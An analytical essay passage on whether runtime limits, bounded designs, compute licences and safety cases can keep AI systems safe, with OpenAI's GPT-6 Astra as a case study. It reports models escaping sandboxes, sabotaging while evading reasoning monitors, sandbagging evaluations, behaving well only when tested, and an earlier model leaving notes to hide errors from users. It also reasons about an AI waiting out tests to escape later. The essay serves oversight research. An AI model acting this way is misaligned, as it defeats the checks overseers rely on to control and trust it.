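The proposal describes each system with a two-by-two table. The rows cover effects inside and outside the system's domain, and the columns give how large those effects could be and how reliably people could interrupt them. A system counts as Bounded AI if the four entries are enough to conclude that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. The bounds should be tighter outside the domain, where people usually have less control.

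Answering these questions requires a good understanding of the domain. Mateusz excludes automating AI safety research as a whole because people understand the field poorly and mistakes could be disastrous. A bounded system could still do parts of that research that people can check.

Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the abilities that bring great benefits there are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. Examples include self-driving cars, medical research, psychotherapy, and software that people's lives depend on.

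### A laboratory assistant

One of Mateusz's examples is an assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or organoids (small lab-grown tissues that resemble organs). It must be able to understand the scientific literature, use what it learns to search through chemical structures, and design experiments and correct them when they go wrong. It must not be good at modelling human psychology or social dynamics, or have the computer skills to copy itself to another machine.

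The proposed safety measures fit into the table like this:

| | Bounds on effects | Ways to interrupt them |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | The search favours drugs similar to ones that people have already tested | A trustworthy person or a non-AI system assesses each experiment before it runs |
| Outside the laboratory | The assistant can't manipulate people or copy itself | Long trials on animals and people come before general use, so doctors can stop a harmful drug |

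The last entry is the weakest. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, millions of patients may have taken it by then, and withdrawing it will not cure them. Mateusz recommends thinking carefully about such delayed effects, but that does not limit them.

The forbidden abilities are also hard to keep out. Mateusz argues that a model for drug research does not need to learn about politics or society. But medical literature includes studies of depression and of how doctors persuade patients to take their pills, so an assistant that understands it will learn some psychology. The required abilities can be dangerous too, because an assistant that can recognise poisonous molecules to reject them could also help someone search for poisons.

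Mateusz also discusses a playful proposal for a much stricter boundary. Developers would train a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian, an ancient language that very few people can read. A weaker AI would translate its answers into English, but only those about medical research. The scientific AI would have to trick the translator before it could trick a person, and if it escaped, Sumerian text in unexpected places online would reveal the escape. However, a sufficiently capable system might learn English after it escaped.

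AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best evidence that a bounded system can be useful. It is valuable to biologists, and Mateusz argues that it will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own. But it does one step of the research and leaves the planning to people, so it is weak evidence about an assistant that runs a whole research project.

Mateusz also points out that general models had uneven abilities in early 2025. OpenAI's o1, for example, could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. Nobody introduced these gaps as a safety measure, and later training could close them.

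### Limits that need a missing ability

Developers can also restrict a system after training, for instance by monitoring its reasoning or withholding tools. According to Mateusz, these restrictions work only if the model lacks the abilities needed to get around them.

Each restriction has to rely on something the model can't do. Having a person approve every experiment works only if the model can't deceive that person, and a sandbox works only if the model can't find a way out.

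This condition is especially hard to meet for software agents. Mateusz's example is an agent that writes and tests software but cannot deliberately plant security flaws or copy itself elsewhere. But a programmer has to recognise a security flaw to fix it, and finding a flaw is also the first step in exploiting it. Since a sandbox is software, an agent that gets better at finding flaws in programs will probably get better at finding them in its sandbox.

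Coding and cybersecurity skills seem to improve together in recent models. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and attributed this to the level AI models had reached in coding. Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and also found a major advance in developing exploits (methods of taking advantage of a known flaw). In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported significant advances in both coding and cybersecurity for a single model, GPT-6 Astra.

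### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, a level that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when it receives only a general goal.

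In one assessment, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. The sandboxes that isolate agents depend on the same kinds of barriers.

Astra is therefore a poor fit for Mateusz's condition. OpenAI still released it two days later, and its argument for the release relies heavily on how the model behaves. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to access those targets in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried. In a separate test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had refused one of its actions.

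These results are encouraging evidence about Astra's disposition, but they do not show that Astra could not defeat its limits if it tried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) suggests that it sometimes could. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read its reasoning, it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Astra therefore behaves better than Sol but is less bounded in Mateusz's sense.

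OpenAI also limits who can use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, starting with a small group of testers. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards catch some of the rest, but the model still has these abilities, and anyone who gets past every safeguard can use them.

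### Objections from readers

One reader of Mateusz's post asked how Bounded AI differs from corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown by people. Mateusz replied that the proposal is about systems too weak to need full corrigibility. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether developers can tell that a system is weak enough.

The reader also doubted that developers yet know how to build an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain but can't reason well about general problems, such as how to take over the world. Astra doesn't settle this, because OpenAI was trying to build a general model. AlphaFold is a counterexample only if predicting protein shapes counts as this kind of reasoning.

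The reader also objected that useful bounded systems would not stop people from building more powerful ones. Even if the leading companies agreed to stop, they said, many others would eventually be able to build dangerous systems, and a world sensible enough to settle for bounded AI would not be rushing ahead now. Mateusz answered that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are available, so changing that view might be possible, though not easy.

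The reader suggested that bounded AI should aim at a "pivotal act", a single decisive use of AI that prevents others from causing a catastrophe. Mateusz agreed that the proposal was "something in this direction". This creates a problem for the table, because an act that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI must have enormous effects outside the laboratory, where the proposal sets the tightest bounds.

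### Many narrow services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a way to get very general abilities without a single general agent. In this model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems perform separate tasks, each with limited resources and time. Some of these services develop new services. Together, the services could eventually do almost anything people wanted, though no single system would pursue broad goals of its own.

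Drexler's example of a safe service is language translation, where a system could become superhuman and still only translate. He argues that a general agent would offer no compelling extra value, because people want the services and could get them from separate systems. Those systems could also compete and check each other's work.

Drexler and Mateusz disagree about how much a bounded system should know. Mateusz wants to keep knowledge of psychology out of the laboratory assistant. Drexler thinks a system with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge, and a translator works better if it knows a lot about the world. Drexler's approach is easier to combine with useful work, but it means relying on the task and its boundaries to restrain a system that may know how to cause harm.

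AI companies have since moved towards general models. Astra, for example, writes software, browses the web and does office work. A reader commenting on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that AI is heading towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity, and that ChatGPT was already more unified than Drexler's writing would have led people to expect. A company could still sell narrow services based on a general model, with separate tools and permissions for each. But every service would rely on a model with the same broad abilities, so these boundaries would be runtime limits and would have to meet Mateusz's condition.

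Drexler does not claim to have solved the problem of controlling general agents. He accepts that powerful services could help people build dangerous agents, and that malicious people could use the services directly.

### Tools that lack one property

In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre argues that AI systems are most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow many systems that lack at least one of these properties. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant can be autonomous and general if it is not very capable. A highly capable, general system would be more manageable if it were passive, answering questions but not acting on its own.

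Capability, generality and autonomy may be hard to keep apart. Aguirre admits that increasing one of them greatly tends to increase the others, and that a very capable and general system may be easy to make autonomous. For example, a programmer could turn a question-answering model into an agent by connecting it to tools. Aguirre suggests training some models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the conversion harder but also make the model less useful for research that requires planning.

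Aguirre estimates that people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up systems that combine all three properties. Scientists with good tools could still make rapid progress, though he accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer. Carlsmith expects the trade-offs to be harsher than Aguirre hopes. AlphaFold supports Aguirre's view, since it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. But the popularity of general agents suggests that many customers want a system that can plan and act by itself.

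### Licensed computation and speed limits

Aguirre proposes that governments limit the computation AI systems use, rather than relying on companies to choose safer designs. Chips would enforce some of the limits. A chip could require a digital licence that covers only a certain amount of work, and then stop until it received another, so withholding the next licence would switch the model off.

Smaller licences would allow a faster stop. If a system performs 10^18 arithmetic operations per second and a licence covers 10^21, it can run for

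10^21 / 10^18 = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. A licence for a tenth as much work would reduce this to less than two minutes, but the chips would need new licences ten times as often.

A speed limit would give people more time to respond. If the staff of Aguirre's slow chief executive worked at five times her speed instead of 50, they would do 40 hours of work rather than 400 while she slept. But an AI system's plan for escaping, if it was a good one, would still work at the lower speed.

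Aguirre proposes initial caps of 10^27 total operations for the computation behind any AI output, including training, and 10^20 operations per second while a system runs. By his rough figures for chips common in 2025, the second cap would allow about 100,000 chips to work together. He sees the caps mainly as a way to prevent runaway progress to superintelligence. He thinks they would probably have to be much lower to prevent other general systems powerful enough to disrupt society.

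The caps would also need regular revision. Better algorithms could produce dangerous abilities with less computation, and as chips become faster, the rules would apply to smaller and smaller groups of them. Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. But people can count computation, which they can't do with an ability such as persuasion.

### Why a competitor may drop a limit

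Even a limit that works well has drawbacks for its users. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. If a monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If it interrupts a task that other companies' software runs through the API, the task stops. OpenAI also monitors every use of tools by Astra's customers, at what it calls a "significant compute cost". Researchers have also measured lower task success in experiments with gates.

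A company has less reason to accept such costs if other people would suffer most of the harm. Suppose a limit costs a company £1 million a year and prevents a 1% yearly chance of a £500 million disaster. On average, the limit prevents £5 million of harm each year, five times its cost. But if the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the limit saves the company an average of £500,000 a year, so the company makes more money without it.

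Aguirre's answer is strict liability, which makes a developer responsible for harm even if nobody can prove negligence. It would apply to systems with all three dangerous properties, while systems that lack one would face lighter rules. In the example, full liability would make the limit worth £5 million to the company. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and Aguirre agrees that liability alone is unsuitable for large-scale risks. He wants regulators to require proof of safety before such systems go into use.

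Competition between countries is harder to regulate. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. If the rival is waiting, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country may well prefer to wait. It can therefore be stable for both to rush or for both to wait, and the outcome depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do.

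This is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does. But both countries have to believe the risk is real. Companies deciding whether to keep an ordinary limit may be in a worse position, because a company that drops one can attract customers immediately and may never have an accident.

### Models that anyone can run

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The user then decides whether to have a gate, a monitor or a stop mechanism, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses Astra, but nobody can cut off a person who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

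These open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capabilities, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months as of October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4–7 months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

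The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's general figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. The paper also notes that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

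If the cybersecurity lag stays at 6–7 months, an open-weight model could match Astra's September 2026 abilities by about March or April 2027. Open models can already do some of this work. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. The fixes revealed where the flaws were. Each attack cost about $1,000.

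Bounds on a model's abilities hold up better after the model is published than runtime limits do. If a published model never learned how to persuade people, deleting a line of software won't give it that skill. Someone could still train it further, but that takes data, expertise and computing power. Aguirre's chip licences would also apply to downloaded models, as long as people ran them on licensed chips.

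### Buying time and false confidence

Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety research takes time. He weighs the benefit of waiting against the harm, assuming that a safe superintelligence could end both ordinary deaths and other threats to civilisation. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he uses 0.1% as a rough yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile if research in that year lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on which of these harms matters more. If research would reduce the risk from 20% to 18%, waiting is better in either case.

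Bounded systems could provide some of the medicines and protections that people hope to get from superintelligence, which would reduce the harm of waiting for it. But they gain time only if people use them instead of more dangerous systems. If companies sell bounded assistants while racing to build unbounded ones, the extra income may even speed up the race.

It is also unclear how much bounded systems could contribute to safety research. Carlsmith considers automating this research a key use of the extra time, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Mateusz excludes the field as a whole from Bounded AI. People would have to divide the research into parts they can check, and they may not be able to check the hardest parts.

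The opposing worry is that success with bounded systems will make people too confident. Mateusz describes how this could happen in high-risk domains. Large benefits encourage optimism, companies fix the problems that affect them in the short term, and nobody prepares for rarer, much larger ones. If the laboratory assistant works for two years without an accident, the laboratory may cite that record to justify putting a stronger, more general model behind the same controls, even though the record came from a model that couldn't deceive the reviewers.

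This worry is most serious when a company restricts a general model after training, because an upgrade can remove the weakness that a limit depended on while the limit itself looks unchanged. Carlsmith favours restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, instead of a single pause after which development resumes as before. The company would then have to check for the forbidden abilities before every upgrade. Even this check can fail, because Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected in OpenAI's adversarial tests. A low score may therefore no longer prove that a model lacks an ability.

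## What evidence would show that the limits suffice?

People can test a claim that the limits suffice only if it specifies the system, its tasks, the level of harm they will tolerate and the period. For the office assistant, the company might claim that for the next three months, while this model pays supplier invoices through this gate, no single fault will cost more than £10,000.

The claim that the limits suffice goes further than claim A, which requires only that limits make some failures rarer or smaller. A gate that cut the company's yearly losses from £100,000 to £50,000 would make claim A true, but losing £50,000 a year might still bankrupt the company.

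*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) counts a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk. People still have to decide how much risk is unacceptable, since they cannot determine that by testing. One misdirected email a month might be acceptable at a printing firm but not at a hospital.

### A safety case for the office assistant

Companies in aviation and nuclear power defend such claims with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

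Richard and colleagues divide such a case into claims, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. A company can have a precise claim and many test results but no good reason to think the results apply to real work. For agents, they consider the connecting argument the weakest of the three parts.

A small safety case for the payments claim could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
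|---|---|---|
| The assistant can pay only through the gate | An inventory of its passwords and connections, and an outside tester's failed attempts to pay another way | The assistant can't find a route that the tester missed |
| The gate allows at most £2,000 a day in total | A proof about the code that adds up the payments | Nobody tampers with the cap or the clock |
| The bookkeeper notices any fault and stops the payments within five days | She caught all 20 wrong payments that the company secretly planted | The assistant does not mislead her (**fails first**) |

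Together these claims limit the loss to 5 × £2,000 = £10,000.

As the model grows more capable, the assumption about the bookkeeper will probably fail first, because the assistant can mislead her with ordinary emails, which the gate permits. A second route to the bank would require a flaw in the software. A model that is much better at hacking than at persuasion might find that route before it could mislead her.

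If the assistant misleads her, the cap still holds, but the loss can continue for the whole three months and reach about £180,000. The company can protect itself by giving her bank statements and delivery records that do not pass through the assistant, so that she has less reason to rely on its emails.

### What a clean record establishes

The company also wants to keep personal data out of the assistant's emails to outsiders. No counter can enforce that, so the company has to measure how often those emails contain personal data.

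If each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

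After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 runs are too few to show that. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 4,700 in a million. Testers would need three million clean runs to support a claim of less than one failure in a million.

The same arithmetic weakens the bookkeeper's perfect score. With only 20 planted payments, she could still be missing as many as 14% of them.

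Evidence is even harder to get for the emails. If the assistant sends 3,000 emails in three months, and the company will accept a 5% chance that at least one of them leaks personal data, the leak rate must be below about 17 per million emails. Showing that would take about 175,000 emails without a leak, or nearly 15 years of the assistant's work. The company could generate test emails much faster, but it would then have to argue that they resemble the real ones.

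### When the bound does not carry over

The bound assumes independent trials. If 1,000 runs use 50 different invoices, 20 times each, and the outcome depends entirely on the invoice, the company has tested only 50 cases, and the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

The record also applies only to the system that produced it. A new model has no record, even if it sits behind the same gate. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps a memory of its work can change without any update, so it is no longer quite the system that people tested a month ago. They recommend setting conditions under which evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

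New tasks cause the same problem. When OpenAI first let staff use its long-running model, it failed in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. Watching the office assistant process a thousand invoices without a problem would teach us little about how it would handle a dispute with a supplier.

The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that models may do this. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of its real work, but recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them. Its failure rate under test is

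2% × 1% = 0.02%.

The model then has an 82% chance of completing 1,000 tests without a failure. If it did, the testers would report an upper bound of 3,000 failures in a million, but the rate in real work would be 20,000 in a million. More tests would not correct this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests.

### What to report about a gate

It follows from Ray's results that a company should report four things about a gate:

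- The exact rule, and the facts that the gate takes on trust, such as the date and the supplier directory.
- The miss rate and the false-block rate at the threshold in use, with the number of examples behind each. A judge that caught all 60 known violations in a test could still miss up to 5% of them.
- The violations and completed tasks when the agent works with the gate switched on, since blocking an agent can change what it proposes next.
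- How far an attacker could raise the miss rate by rewording what the judge reads.

A company that reports only that its gate blocked 98% of attacks leaves out most of this evidence. The gate might also have blocked half of the legitimate work, and the attacks might have come from a fixed list that attackers could not adapt.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI proposed a form of safety case for its own research in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The company wrote that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for its actions. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because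 each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company. They would therefore not require a safety case for the office assistant. But some of them address weaknesses that any safety case would have. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to disguise it. Developers should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

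卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's review process. Once the training team has written its safety case, someone else looks for holes in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the team must respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

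The dissent report is a good idea because it challenges the connecting argument, which Richard and colleagues expect to be the weakest part of agent safety cases. However, all the reviewers with a veto work for the company that wants the run to continue.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks full implementation would be a great improvement, but he does not think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

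Counting attempted violations would give the company better evidence than counting only completed ones. If an agent tries to pay a stranger 500 times and the gate stops 499 of the payments, a record of completed violations leaves out the 499 attempts that show how heavily the company depends on the gate.

In November, OpenAI described a related process that does extend to deployment. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. At each stage the company judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Outsiders can check that judgement only if they know how much harm OpenAI tolerates and can see the evidence.

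### The outside assessments

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce studies how to test and oversee AI models, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with agreed models, training data, code and monitoring records |
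| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed | Saved versions of the model and records of that run. METR chooses what to investigate within it |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks with selected models, test results and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to models and systems. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some |

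Apollo's assessment is the closest to a safety case. Mowshowitz reports that it will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about training matters because, according to UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised later versions of itself to hide errors from users.

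Most of this work concerns how models behave, not how well the limits around them hold. The main exceptions are Apollo's question about detection and a second METR assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says the scope of that assessment was still under discussion. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

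The agreements restrict what the public will learn. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, so readers may be unable to check some conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects its report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

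Critics say these agreements fall short of what OpenAI promised. In September, after Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but calls the access they grant "nothing like employee level". The assessors work for short periods, cannot use the company's Slack, and can speak only to certain staff. He adds that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves much of what the assessors may see and sets different terms for each.

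Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired shortly before the agreements also see those agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns.

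Some of the critics have disputes with OpenAI. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing the company over copyright. But the main facts do not depend on the critics, because OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its own announcement that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI also promises only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The company calls this a first phase, and Apollo calls its own part an ambitious first step. The agreements are useful, but they do not yet fulfil the pledge.

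Wider access would not be enough by itself, because someone also has to read the material. Mother Jones reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had so many records to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

### Four measurements

Much of the disagreement about limits on present systems could be settled by measuring four things.

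| Measurement | Result in favour of relying on limits | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in ordinary deployment | Few failures in large random samples of real work | Many failures in work that raised no alarm |
| Failure rate of successive models under the same limits | The rate stays flat or falls | The rate rises with capability |
| Completed work with and without limits | A small loss, even on long tasks | A loss so large that users switch the limits off |
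| Joint failures of separate layers | About as rare as independence predicts | One attack often defeats several layers |

The reviewers who sample ordinary work should come from outside the company, because the company has an interest in a low failure count. Even a sample of 3,000 tasks with no failures would support only an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate.

To measure the effect of capability, testers would keep the limits and tasks the same and change only the model. A low failure rate could mean that the limits are strong or that the model rarely tries to get past them. To tell which, testers can run each model twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to get past the limits. If the failure rate stays low in the ordinary runs but rises from one model to the next in the others, the company is relying increasingly on the models' good behaviour, which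 should worry people who trust the limits even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter isolation caused OpenAI "significant costs and delays", but that phrase is too vague to weigh against the harm prevented. A better measure of the burden of limits would count finished tasks per week and the hours people spent on approvals and false alarms. The argument that competition will force companies to drop limits is much weaker if well-designed limits reduce finished work by 2% than if they reduce it by 30%.

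To find out whether layers fail together, testers could run the same set of, say, 10,000 attacks against a sandbox and a monitor separately. If each misses 100 and their misses are unrelated, about one attack should get past both. If 60 do, the second layer stops only 40 of the 100 attacks that get past the first, and a safety case that multiplied the two miss rates would understate the risk by a factor of 60. The test also needs attacks that a capable adversary has adapted to both layers, since an old list of attacks may make the layers look more independent than they are.

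### Why these tests cannot settle claim B

Good results on all four measurements would be strong evidence for relying on limits with present systems, and fair evidence for the next model if it is only slightly more capable. If failure rates stayed flat over five generations of models, people who expect limits to fail soon should change their minds about the sixth generation. But a superintelligence would be far more capable than any system measured, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue that far.

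Testing the superintelligence itself would not help much either. If the limits hold, the test will be clean. If they do not, the system may still stay inside until the test is over. Suppose people think that the limits have a 50% chance of holding, and that a system able to escape would wait with a probability of 95%. After a clean test, the probability that the limits hold is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%.

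Repeating the test a thousand times would add little evidence if the system had decided at the start to wait, because every clean result would follow from that one decision.
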